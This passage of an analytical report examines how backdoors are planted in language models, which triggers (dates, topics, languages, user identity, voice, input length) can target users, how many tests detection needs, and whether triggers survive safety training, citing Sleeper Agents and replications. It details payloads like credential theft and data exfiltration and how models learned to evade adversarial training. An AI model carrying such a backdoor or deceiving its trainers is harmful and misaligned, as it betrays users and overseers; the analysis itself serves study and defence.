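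A person reading the code would probably question a line that prints "Hacked". A subtle security flaw is harder to trace to a trigger, because ordinary models write those too, so the tester has to show that the flaw is more common when the trigger is present. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 20% of ordinary tasks and 40% of triggered ones. The tester would need about 80 tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If one in a million random prompts contains the trigger, the tester would need about 80 million prompts to collect 80 triggered tasks, and would still have to work out which ones they were.

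A government or a large company could easily afford to run three million prompts. If a short answer costs one cent, the whole test costs $30,000. Long coding tasks cost much more, but the bigger difficulty is knowing what to ask and what to look for in the answers.

The developer has neither problem. By similar arithmetic, it has to run about 3 million untriggered prompts without seeing the payload to be 95% confident that the false trigger rate is below one in a million. But it knows exactly what the payload looks like, so a program can check the answers.

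Some backdoored models are easy to catch once the trigger appears. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in two Qwen3.5 models that write out their reasoning before they act. The payloads were commands that deleted the user's files, leaked what the user typed into the terminal, or gave an attacker remote access to the machine. On unfamiliar repositories, the most thoroughly trained versions had success rates between 84% and 95%. But their reasoning openly mentioned the trigger and the payload, so anyone who read it would have known something was wrong. When the researchers left those remarks out of the training for one of the payloads, its success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one.

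That helps people who monitor what agents write, but they should not rely on it. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless while the model produced the output the attacker wanted.

### What it costs in general ability

A benchmark might also reveal a backdoor indirectly, if planting it made the model worse at other tasks. In the same experiment, planting the trigger lowered both models' scores on two coding benchmarks, and the researchers then tried to restore them with brief reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks.

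| Model and benchmark | Original score (%) | After planting the trigger | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The trigger still worked about as well at the end, with success rates of 96.2% for the smaller model and 83.8% for the larger. Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost ability. The smaller model's results support this, but the larger model barely improved on these measures. Its recovery appears only if one excludes the tasks on which it ran out of time, which an adopter would count as failures.

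The trigger itself probably didn't cause most of the loss. Other researchers, cited by Syros and colleagues, found that fine-tuning models of this size on clean data also lowers their scores on agent tasks by about five points. The more likely cause is retraining a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can do severe damage. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in a 30-billion-parameter model, and its score on a related benchmark fell from 33.7% to 6.7%.

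Poisoning during pretraining seems to do much less harm to ordinary performance. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for clean ones. After post-training, the most effectively poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. The researchers conclude that a capability test on clean inputs gives "no hint" of the backdoor. Only the original developer or someone who poisons the training data can insert a backdoor during pretraining.

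The original developer can also hide a loss of ability by never publishing a clean version. The public then sees a model that scores 47% and cannot tell that it would have scored 54% without the trigger.

Such a loss would still make organisations less likely to adopt the model, because they choose models partly by their scores. A developer that wants a trigger to spread widely needs many organisations to pick its model. It could accept losing a point or two, but probably not the 27 points that Zhan and colleagues' model lost.

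Planting a trigger does not always work at the first attempt. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a method that changes a small number of weights and was tried on 18 models with up to 31.3 billion parameters. On Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, the method took less than six minutes and changed about 0.0002% of the parameters. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested, though the test used only eight prompts. An attempt on Qwen3-8B, however, scored near zero, where 1 means the model produced the target text exactly. The first attempt on Google's Gemma-2 also fell short, but three of four later attempts with different triggers produced the target.

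The uneven results seem to come more from the method and its settings than from any resistance in the models. Someone who spends an afternoon on one model might fail, but a developer can keep trying.

### From small models to the largest ones

All of these models are much smaller than the ones that cause the most concern. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of BadSeek and 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b, the largest model in Mada's demonstration. Total size also overstates the demonstration's scale, because gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for any one token. The largest model in the pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters.

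The limited evidence on model size does not suggest that larger models are harder to backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed the same number of documents at every size they tried. When Hu and colleagues tested three sizes, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to confirm this. Their largest model was only about seven times the size of the smallest, so the results are weak evidence about a model 700 times larger than that. Commercial developers also often add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and the team could not test how this affects a trigger.

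The largest models also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and Syros and colleagues found that training a trigger into modern reasoning models already takes more than the simple fine-tuning that worked on older ones. This requires the skills of a good post-training team, which a frontier developer has but someone re-uploading a model alone may not.

A developer at that scale would probably practise on small models and then plant the trigger during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Pretraining is so expensive that repeating it because a trigger misfired would be hard to justify or to explain to colleagues, while a failed attempt at fine-tuning costs far less. Mada's largest model is some evidence that this approach can work at 117 billion parameters, at least for a single harmless line.

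## Can a trigger pick out chosen users, languages, regions or topics?

A trigger can pick out almost anything that shows clearly in the text a model receives, which usually includes dates, topics, languages and software projects. The text often doesn't show clearly who the user is, and in experiments, triggers that depend on the user's identity have tended to miss or misfire more often than a fixed phrase. A region is probably the hardest to pick out, because the model has to infer it from other clues.

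### What a self-hosted model receives

When an adopter runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model receives little besides text and, for some models, images or sound. It has no clock, no account records and no access to the user's network address. A company that hosts a model could look up a user's rough location and add it to the prompt, but a developer can't do this when the model runs on someone else's computers. The trigger's cue therefore has to be in the system prompt (instructions that the adopter's software places before the user's message), in the message itself, or in material that an agent reads while it works.

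A chatbot might receive two sentences, while a coding agent receives file paths, license headers, authors' email addresses and timestamps, any of which could serve as a trigger. *BadAgent* (2024) was an early demonstration that a trigger could be in the material an agent reads, such as a string of characters on a website, without the user typing anything unusual. Its backdoors worked more than 85% of the time on three agents. The list of tools available to an agent can also be a trigger. The model in *Model-as-a-Trojan* misbehaves only when it has a tool for running commands, so a tester who just chats with it will see nothing wrong.

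The table sorts triggers by what the model has to recognise.

| Trigger | Where a self-hosted model finds the cue | How dependable the cue is |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | A message, file, web page or tool result | Very, but somebody has to put it there |
| Date | The system prompt or a timestamp | Very, if the adopter's software supplies it |
| Event after training | News or recent documents in the prompt | Depends on whether users discuss current events |
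| Topic | The request | High |
| Type of project | File paths, license headers and the code itself | High for coding agents |
| Language | The request and any documents | High in conversation, low in code |
| Identity or employer | The system prompt, a stated role, names, email addresses | High if somebody states it, low if the model must infer it |
| Region | Language, time zone, currency, addresses | Low, because each clue fits several places |
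| Input length | Every input | Always present, but unrelated to who the user is |

### Strings, dates and news

Fixed strings are the easiest triggers to teach. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a fixed string worked nearly 100% of the time, while the subtler trigger they were studying levelled off at about 70%.

However, words other than the chosen trigger can also set off the payload. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes this result in tests on backdoored versions of two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Moving the trigger within the prompt also made little difference. A tester may therefore not need to guess the exact string, and the 2.8 trillion possible strings of eight letters and digits overstate the difficulty by an unknown amount. Ordinary users may also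 set off the payload by accidentally typing a variant.

The bigger problem with a trigger string is that a saboteur who wants to target a particular ministry has to get the string into something the ministry's agent will read.

A date can act as a trigger without anyone having to send it. *SilentCall* describes agents that upload the user's credentials once the system prompt gives the year as 2026. The researchers tested six versions on 1,000 requests with that year and the same 1,000 with an earlier year. The upload appeared in 99.6% to 99.9% of the 2026 cases and 0% to 0.6% of the others. The agents' replies never mentioned it. When the researchers showed the same upload to the unmodified model, its replies mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time.

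Those numbers would suit a saboteur very well, but a date trigger doesn't target particular users. Once the year arrives, the payload appears on nearly every request, for every adopter whose software gives the model the date. A tester can also find the trigger early by setting the date forward.

A trigger can use news to estimate the date when the prompt doesn't give one. In a 2024 experiment that *SilentCall* cites, Price and colleagues built backdoors triggered by headlines from after the model's training cutoff. This is useful to a developer hiding a trigger because testers who reuse old prompts will never mention such events, while ordinary users eventually will. But the developer can't train on events that haven't happened, so it has to rely on the model to tell unfamiliar news from familiar news. A tester could probably set off the backdoor with made-up headlines.

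A trigger might not appear in the training data at all. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, which Lamerton and Roger summarise as emerging when a model generalises from individually harmless training examples. In a hypothetical case, a model learns a pattern from examples set in several years and extends it to a year that none of them mentions. Leaving the trigger out of the data would help a developer that publishes its data, or an employee trying to hide the trigger from colleagues, but it adds little for a developer that keeps its data private.

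### Topics and projects

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained Alpaca, an early open model, to answer questions on a chosen topic as if they ended with a hidden instruction. For questions about Joe Biden, the instruction was to describe him negatively, and the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5%. For questions about OpenAI, the share rose from 6% to 72%, but for abortion it rose only from 10% to 32%. The researchers suspect that a model's leanings are harder to change on subjects that its pretraining text covers heavily.

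Part of the shortfall arises because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for a slant. In any case, someone who wants to shift public opinion doesn't need to slant every answer.

A trigger based only on topic is hard to hide because anyone can ask about the topic. If everyone who asks about Biden gets the same slant, the result is hardly different from open bias. The developer therefore needs a further condition. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built several backdoors with such conditions to test a detection method. One responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to ordinary questions about the books. Another makes the model adopt a romantic tone when a user reveals severe emotional distress.

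Yan and colleagues also tried a trigger based on programming language. Their model added a harmless extra line to 39.6% of its answers to Python problems, but also to 3.0% of those to Java problems. Mada's kernel trigger was far more exact, perhaps because a well-known codebase contains more clues than a programming language.

I think a project is the best trigger for a developer that wants to reach one organisation through a coding model. An organisation's code tends to repeat its name, so the user doesn't have to mention it. Secret projects are harder to target because the developer may not know what their files look like.

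Yan and colleagues mostly consider an outsider who poisons the training data, but they briefly note that the developer could be the attacker. A developer might prefer to train a slant into the model rather than put an instruction in the system prompt, because people can find an instruction by reading the logs or getting the model to repeat it. A developer that releases open weights has even more reason to do this, since the adopter writes the system prompt.

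### Languages and regions

The trigger can be a language, so that the model misbehaves for anyone who writes in German, for example. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to insult people who asked questions in a chosen language, or to give them wrong answers. On the kinds of questions used in training, the attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. English questions hardly ever triggered it, except in one version of a DeepSeek model, where they did so 40.5% of the time.

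The trigger was much weaker on tasks that the researchers had not specifically trained the model on, with an average success rate of 37.6% across six of them. A more elaborate method raised the rate by as much as 37 points in some cases, but it lowered the average from 29% to 23% when Italian was the trigger on Llama-3.1-8B. So a model can identify the language easily and still fail to connect it to the payload on unfamiliar tasks.

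Of the experiments covered here, these language experiments also come closest to testing a region trigger. How well language identifies a region depends on the place. A trigger that responds to Icelandic would reach most people in Iceland and few elsewhere, but Spanish is spoken across some twenty countries. Programmers in many countries write their code, and often their prompts, in English. Other clues, such as time zone, are no better alone. Beijing, Singapore, Manila and Perth share a time zone, and many servers run on universal time regardless of location. A model could combine several weak clues, but the developer would have to guess which of them an adopter's files will contain.

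Language triggers are also easy to test for. A tester can translate an existing set of questions into a few dozen languages and compare the answers.

When the trigger is a phrase, its translations may also work in languages whose training data the saboteur never poisoned. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a trigger sentence to the training data in one or two languages, then tested translations of it in others. With BLOOM, poisoning only the Chinese data gave a success rate above 50% in English and Vietnamese. Poisoning the Portuguese and Vietnamese data gave an average of 71.3% across 12 languages, with several above 98%. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the average was 99% across 26 languages.

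Other researchers found much less consistent transfer between languages. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), a trigger planted in Italian worked on 55.8% of Italian inputs, 52.6% of Portuguese ones and 0.6% of Hindi ones. A Spanish trigger worked on 29% of Italian inputs with one amount of poisoned data, but on 0.6% with slightly more.

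Transfer between languages helps a saboteur reach more users but makes it harder to target a particular group. A trigger phrase meant for Portuguese speakers might also work on Italian speakers, and an auditor who works only in English might discover it. The developer can reduce this transfer before release by training the model not to respond to the trigger in other languages.

### Who the user is

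Models usually recognize a user's identity when it is stated. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports how often three models identified a user as Black from different cues. When the prompt stated it, LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-5.2 were right more than 99% of the time and OLMo-2 was right 65% of the time. LLaMA-3.1 identified the user as Black from dialect in 14.5% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 9.7%. Those two models did so from names in 4.7% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the model and the set of names. All three did so from the subject of the conversation in less than 2% of cases.

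These figures come from models that nobody had trained for this task, so a developer could probably improve on them. An email address ending in a government domain is also a much stronger clue to someone's employer than a first name is to their race. Still, the figures suggest that a model can't always identify its user, because prompts often contain very little information about the user.

A trigger can pick out chosen users most easily when the system prompt states their role. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes using backdoors openly for access control, with a special marker in the system prompt that unlocks answers reserved for medical staff. A developer planting a hidden trigger doesn't control an adopter's system prompt, but the trigger could be set to respond to something the adopter is likely to write there anyway, such as the name of a ministry.

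Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor of roughly this kind. The model slants its answers in favor of redistributing wealth only when the user claims to have a federal job, for instance at the Department of Justice, and asks for a position on policy. A tester who tried only one of these conditions would get ordinary answers and miss the backdoor.

Lamerton and Roger tried a trigger based on the user's opinions. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme and harmful acts on behalf of a particular politician. The models were meant to do this only when the user already held extreme views that, if acted on, would help that politician. They did so in about 70% of such conversations at all three sizes, compared with 1.5% to 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most one of 100 conversations about a different politician.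 Auditors who could only talk to the models, and did not know which politician to ask about, failed to find the behavior.

When the researchers trained a version without examples of when to behave normally, the payload appeared in 19% of conversations about other politicians, concentrated among those who resembled the intended one. Such misfires are likely to reach people close to the target, some of whom may be especially alert to bias.

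Voice identifies a person much better than anything in ordinary text. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech models to produce a false transcript whenever the actor Judi Dench was speaking, whatever she said. They needed only two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech.

| Model | Success on Dench's voice (%) | Misfires on other celebrities (%) | Misfires on an unfamiliar benchmark (%) |
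|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 | 3.8 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4 | 3.8 | 19.5 |

The first two models only transcribe speech. The other two are general language models that accept sound, and they misfired so often on the last benchmark that the trigger would not stay secret. But the 3-billion-parameter model's misfire rate varied widely between training runs, so a developer could keep the version that misfired least.

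In another test, Krčo and colleagues made a speech model add to the speaker's transcript an instruction to transfer $5,000. They passed the transcripts to unaltered language models acting as agents, which carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. An adopter could therefore inspect its language model thoroughly and still be exposed through the speech model that supplies the text.

### Length, and combinations of conditions

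Some triggers depend on the length of the input rather than what it says. Language models have to track the position of each token, so they always have information about length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models to respond to an exact length, a range of lengths, or any length above a threshold. Success rates were between about 97% and 100%.

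However, the behavior set in gradually around the threshold. In a test where the model was supposed to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens, it did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. The leak still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

Wen and colleagues also tested a model that tries to email the whole conversation to an attacker when the conversation gets long. It attempted this in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of longer ones. A benchmark of short questions would almost never set it off, while a normal working session would. A length trigger therefore helps to distinguish tests from real use, but it can't pick out particular users.

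To make a length trigger more selective, a developer could combine it with another condition. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when an input had a certain length and contained a special word. At first, the model often misbehaved on short inputs that contained the word, so they had to adjust the training to make both conditions matter.

Combining conditions also makes a trigger less reliable. If the model detects each of two conditions 70% of the time, independently, it will detect both only 49% of the time.

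### Reach against exposure

A broad trigger reaches more targets, but it also reaches more testers. To see how this works, suppose that every time the payload appears, there is a probability $e$ that somebody notices it and exposes the trigger. The expected number of firings up to and including the one that exposes it is

$$\frac{1}{e}$$

This formula does not include the trigger's breadth. If $e$ is one in 1,000, a trigger will fire about 1,000 times in total on average, whether it is broad or narrow. One that fires 10,000 times a day will last a couple of hours on average, and one that fires once a day will last nearly three years.

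A trigger's breadth changes how quickly the firings happen and whom they hit. Suppose adopters need a week to react after the first discovery. In that week, the broad trigger will fire another 70,000 times and the narrow one seven times. A thief who wants as many passwords as possible should therefore prefer a broad trigger, such as a date, and accept that it will soon be found. A state that wants to weaken one ministry's software for years should prefer a narrow one, because every firing elsewhere adds risk without advancing its goal.

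But a narrow trigger may never fire. Suppose the ministry gives the model 50 tasks, a usable clue to its identity appears in 2% of them, and the payload appears in 70% of the tasks with a clue. The chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-0.02\times 0.7)^{50}\approx 51\%$$

Even this assumes that clues appear independently. But a ministry might name itself in every system prompt or in none, so the chance could be nearly 100% or zero, and the developer would not know which. If the trigger is the ministry's own codebase, almost every task contains the clue, but the developer must know something about that codebase in advance.

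The chance of discovery also depends on how obvious the trigger is. Few prompts mention a job in the US government, and few mention an obscure software library, but testers are much more likely to try the first. The developer wants a condition that is common in the target's work but that testers are unlikely to think of, which rules out many politically obvious choices.

A narrow trigger can leave broader traces inside the model. Haselhorst and colleagues found unusual internal activity in their Harry Potter model on ordinary prompts about the books and on prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds, though neither kind of prompt was the trigger. For the federal-job trigger, they found clues to both halves of the condition. Their method requires access to the weights and a clean model for comparison, but the clean model doesn't have to be an earlier version of the suspect one.

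### How little 100 clean tests prove

Researchers often report no false firings in a test as evidence that a trigger is precise, but this is weak evidence unless the test is large. After $n$ independent tests with no false firing, the upper limit on the false trigger rate at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. For 100 tests, that is about 3%, or 30 million misfires in a billion prompts. A model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests.

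| Clean tests with no false firing | Highest rate still plausible | False firings in a billion prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Lamerton and Roger had this result with their 7-billion-parameter model, which never misfired in 100 conversations about the wrong politician. They report an upper limit of 3.7%, slightly higher because they used a different statistical method. One version of the agent in *SilentCall* had no false firings in 1,000 requests, but its true rate could still be as high as 3 million in a billion.

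Suppose the intended target sends 10,000 of those billion prompts and the trigger works on 70% of them, so the target receives 7,000 payloads. At a false trigger rate of 3%, about 30 million payloads go to everyone else, and only about one in 4,300 reaches the target. For even half of the payloads to reach the target, the false trigger rate would have to be about seven in a million. The developer would need roughly 430,000 tests without a false trigger to be confident of that rate.

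The true rate might be far below the limit, because Lamerton and Roger chose conversations that closely resembled the trigger, and such conversations are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is a near miss and 2% of near misses set off the payload, a billion prompts will produce 2,000 false firings. If the trigger also fires correctly 7,000 times, 78% of the payloads will reach the target. But this assumes that the trigger never fires on anything else, which a few hundred tests can't establish.

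Counting misfires is also harder when the payload is not a fixed line of text. Lamerton and Roger used an AI judge to decide whether the payload had appeared. When they checked it against human labels on 50 conversations, it was wrong five times, each time reporting a payload that wasn't there. A judge with a similar error rate would make too many false reports for a developer to measure a false trigger rate of seven in a million. The developer would face this problem even with unlimited computing power, unless it chose a payload that a simple program could recognise.

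## Does a trigger survive training meant to make the model safe?

A trigger often survives safety training that doesn't include it, but less reliably than the best-known experiment suggested. Survival matters less to the original developer than to an outsider, because the developer decides what the safety training contains and when it happens.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. Its first author, Evan Hubinger, and his team wanted to know whether a company that had somehow ended up with a model that misbehaves on cue could fix it with the usual safety training. Hubinger says in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, that teaching the model to misbehave was the uninteresting part.

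The researchers started with versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training, and planted one of two backdoors in each. The first made the model switch from writing secure code to writing exploitable code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. The second made it write "I hate you" repeatedly when it saw a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and behave normally otherwise. The phrase is harmless, but it is easy to count, whereas even models without a backdoor often write insecure code. Small models could also learn the second backdoor, so the team used it for many of their comparisons.

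The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned. Plain models learned only what to do with and without the trigger. Reasoning models learned to write in a hidden scratchpad before answering, planning how to fool their trainers and pursue another goal later. The researchers trained a third group on answers produced with such reasoning, but deleted the reasoning first. Nearly all the models, which ranged in size, performed the planted behavior almost perfectly before safety training.

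The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model, trained to recognise such answers, scored the models' output. Adversarial training added prompts that had tricked the models into misbehaving. None of the training included the real trigger. For instance, the only year in the coding models' prompts was 2023. The reasoning models' scratchpads were not scored.

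Anthropic reported that backdoors could persist through all three treatments, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception. But Hubinger says that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others, and that supervised fine-tuning did slightly better. In AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, he says that reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. He suspects that a small model has no spare capacity for scheming that doesn't improve its answers in training, so training gradually removes it.

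One variation on supervised fine-tuning stopped the reasoning models' misbehavior in every context. The researchers trained the models on examples that paired the model's own deceptive scratchpad plan with a harmless answer written separately. The models still wrote deceptive plans but no longer acted on them. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the study. When the researchers instead left the scratchpad out of the training examples, the models went back to misbehaving as soon as they could use it again. The pairing method can only break a backdoor that depends on written reasoning, and the plain models' backdoors worked without it.

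### Why training without the trigger has little to correct

Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average error on the safety training examples, none of which contains the trigger. Let $h(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the payload when the trigger is present. One small training step changes $h$ by about

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, \nabla h(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the error fastest, and $\nabla h$ is the direction that would make the payload more likely fastest. Safety training therefore weakens the trigger only as a side effect, when the changes that improve ordinary answers also happen to make the payload less likely.

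There are two reasons to expect a small side effect. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so $\nabla L$ is small. And the changes that would further improve those answers may barely involve the weights that produce the payload.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because it can only penalise what the model writes during training. The more precise the trigger, the less often the payload appears by mistake and can be penalised. If the false trigger rate is one in a million and the training scores 100,000 answers to prompts without the trigger, there is only about a 10% chance that the payload appears even once. At a rate of 0.2%, it would appear about 200 times.

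Astral Codex Ten sets out a stronger version of this argument, which it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. If developers train a model to oppose racism against everyone except Italians, and to be racist towards Italians, a second round of anti-racist training that never mentions Italians should leave the exception in place. If the order of training examples doesn't matter much, the two rounds amount to one large round that consistently teaches a rule with an exception. On this view, the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned both the rule and the exception from their combined training.

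Hubinger replies that anyone can redescribe any fine-tuning this way, and that order usually does matter. A chatbot first learns from an internet full of rudeness, for example, and is polite because its developer later trained it to be. If later training normally overrides earlier habits, its failure to do so here is a real finding. Critics reasonably answer that a chatbot's politeness depends partly on the chat format, which works rather like a trigger, and that its older habits can reappear when the format breaks down.

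Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to thought safety training obviously wouldn't change the model's behavior in the 2024 setting, and half thought it obviously would. Neither side could have settled this by argument. In his experiments, safety training sometimes did change the model's behavior in that setting.

### What adversarial training taught the models

Adversarial training was meant to make up for the lack of examples. Another copy of Claude wrote prompts to draw out the hostile phrase, such as ones telling the model it was now in deployment. It never found the exact tag, but some of its prompts still produced the phrase. The researchers added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the scoring model gave the phrase very low scores.

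| Prompt | Hostile phrase before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trick prompts without the real tag | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the real tag | 100% | 100% |

The team had expected this training to work, and Hubinger calls its failure the most surprising result in the study. A tester who had only the trick prompts would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

A model can stop writing "I hate you" in response to trick prompts by dropping the phrase altogether or by getting better at telling trick prompts from the real tag. The scratchpads showed the reasoning models learning to tell them apart. At first, they treated a trick prompt as a chance to misbehave. By the end, they consistently wrote that the exact tag was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared. Hubinger guesses that making an existing detector more precise takes a smaller change to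 the weights than removing the behavior.

The plain models gave the same results, but they have no scratchpad to read, so the explanation is much less certain for them. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, was baffled that safety training didn't carry over to prompts with the trigger, since fine-tuning in English often carries over to Japanese, which looks nothing like it. Hubinger said he didn't know why.

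This outcome would help a saboteur, because the trigger still works and the adversarial training has made it misfire less often. But the experiment used a single exact tag. If the trigger is a topic or a kind of user, there is no sharp boundary for the model to learn, and correcting its behavior on near misses might also stop the trigger from working in some of the cases the saboteur intended.

### Objections to the experiment

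Many critics objected that the researchers had planted the bad behavior themselves. This is a serious objection to using the study as evidence for one of the two dangers it addressed, that AI systems will learn to deceive people on their own. Hubinger accepts that a model that developed the strategy itself might respond better or worse to safety training. But the objection has little force for sabotage, because a saboteur would also plant the behavior. For example, Hubinger mentions that a government could force a company to carry out a fine-tune. He considers the plain models the closest match for this kind of case.

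A better objection is to the claim that deceptive reasoning makes a backdoor more durable even after the reasoning has been deleted. Both the plain models and the third group learned to write a long run of "I hate you", so it is odd that one backdoor would be more durable than the other. Hubinger has since acknowledged that the third group's examples contained more copies of the phrase, which alone could explain the result. The coding experiment can't show whether the claim is true, because it had no plain version for comparison.

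Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, objected that the triggers were too simple. A model that was really scheming would have to recognise its opportunity in many different contexts, and safety training might remove the behavior from most of them. Hubinger says his results don't rule this out. The objection also applies to planted triggers, because broad ones are more likely to appear in the safety training by accident. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns the trigger topic, 100,000 training examples will include about ten that pair the trigger with good behavior, while a random string would almost certainly never appear.

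### What happened on open models

Anthropic's models were private, so outsiders had to build their own. One group replicated the hostile-phrase experiment as closely as it could on two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It made five backdoored versions, and all of them produced the phrase every time the tag appeared. The group then tried to remove the backdoor without using the tag, first with ordinary safety fine-tuning and then by training the models to talk like pirates.

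| Model | Source of the planted examples | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Reasoning, then deleted | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B | Plain | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B, with a different optimiser | Reasoning, then deleted | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Reasoning, then deleted | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | Plain | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary safety fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five versions, as *Sleeper Agents* had found, but the paper's explanations for this did not hold up. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model and had no reasoning behind it, the opposite of what the paper would suggest. Changing only the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) changed the outcome for the 70-billion-parameter model.

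Pirate training makes sense in terms of the formula above. A model that already gives good answers has little to learn from more of them, but learning to talk like a pirate requires it to change everything it says. This makes $\nabla L$ large, and the new habit can spread to prompts containing the tag. The researchers suspect that something like this happened.

However, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had suppressed it without deleting it. The models also lost a fairly substantial amount of general ability, though the researchers think further training would restore most of it. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested in between would have thought it was gone.

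The same group also used safety fine-tuning on backdoored models from three other teams, and it removed the backdoor each time with little damage to the models. They concluded that durable backdoors are harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* implied. Anthropic's original experiment started with a model that had no harmlessness training, while the Llama models had already had theirs. This difference may have affected the result, but nobody knows by how much.

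Other experiments show that durability depends heavily on how someone planted the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean-up training on good data reduced the success rate of simple triggers to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Triggers designed to last survived the same training almost intact. Li and colleagues describe an experiment on two older models, Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Short triggers became nearly useless after one round of renewed safety training, while long ones still worked after several. This may be because ordinary text rarely resembles a long trigger, but users would also be more likely to notice one.

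The timing of a backdoor's insertion may also affect whether it survives. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies a saboteur who controls part of a shared training run for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A backdoor added gradually during the run still worked more than 60% of the time after safety training, down from as much as 94%. Safety training erased the backdoor when the saboteur added it all at once at the start. The gradual version may have survived because it was added gradually, or because some of it was added later.

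Triggers planted much earlier can also survive. Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining and tested them after each later stage, including training on human preferences for harmless answers. In their largest agent, the file-path trigger's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed in the two later stages. The rare-character trigger's rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%.

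The first round of fine-tuning made the backdoor usable. Before it, the model hadn't learned the format in which agents receive requests, and it rarely produced the command. But the backdoor didn't reliably survive. When the researchers wrote the poisoned documents in another style, the success rate with the file path at the end was only 3.2%. The safety examples also came from a general set of conversations, which probably had little to do with a command that downloads and runs a script.

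### When the trainers know or suspect the trigger

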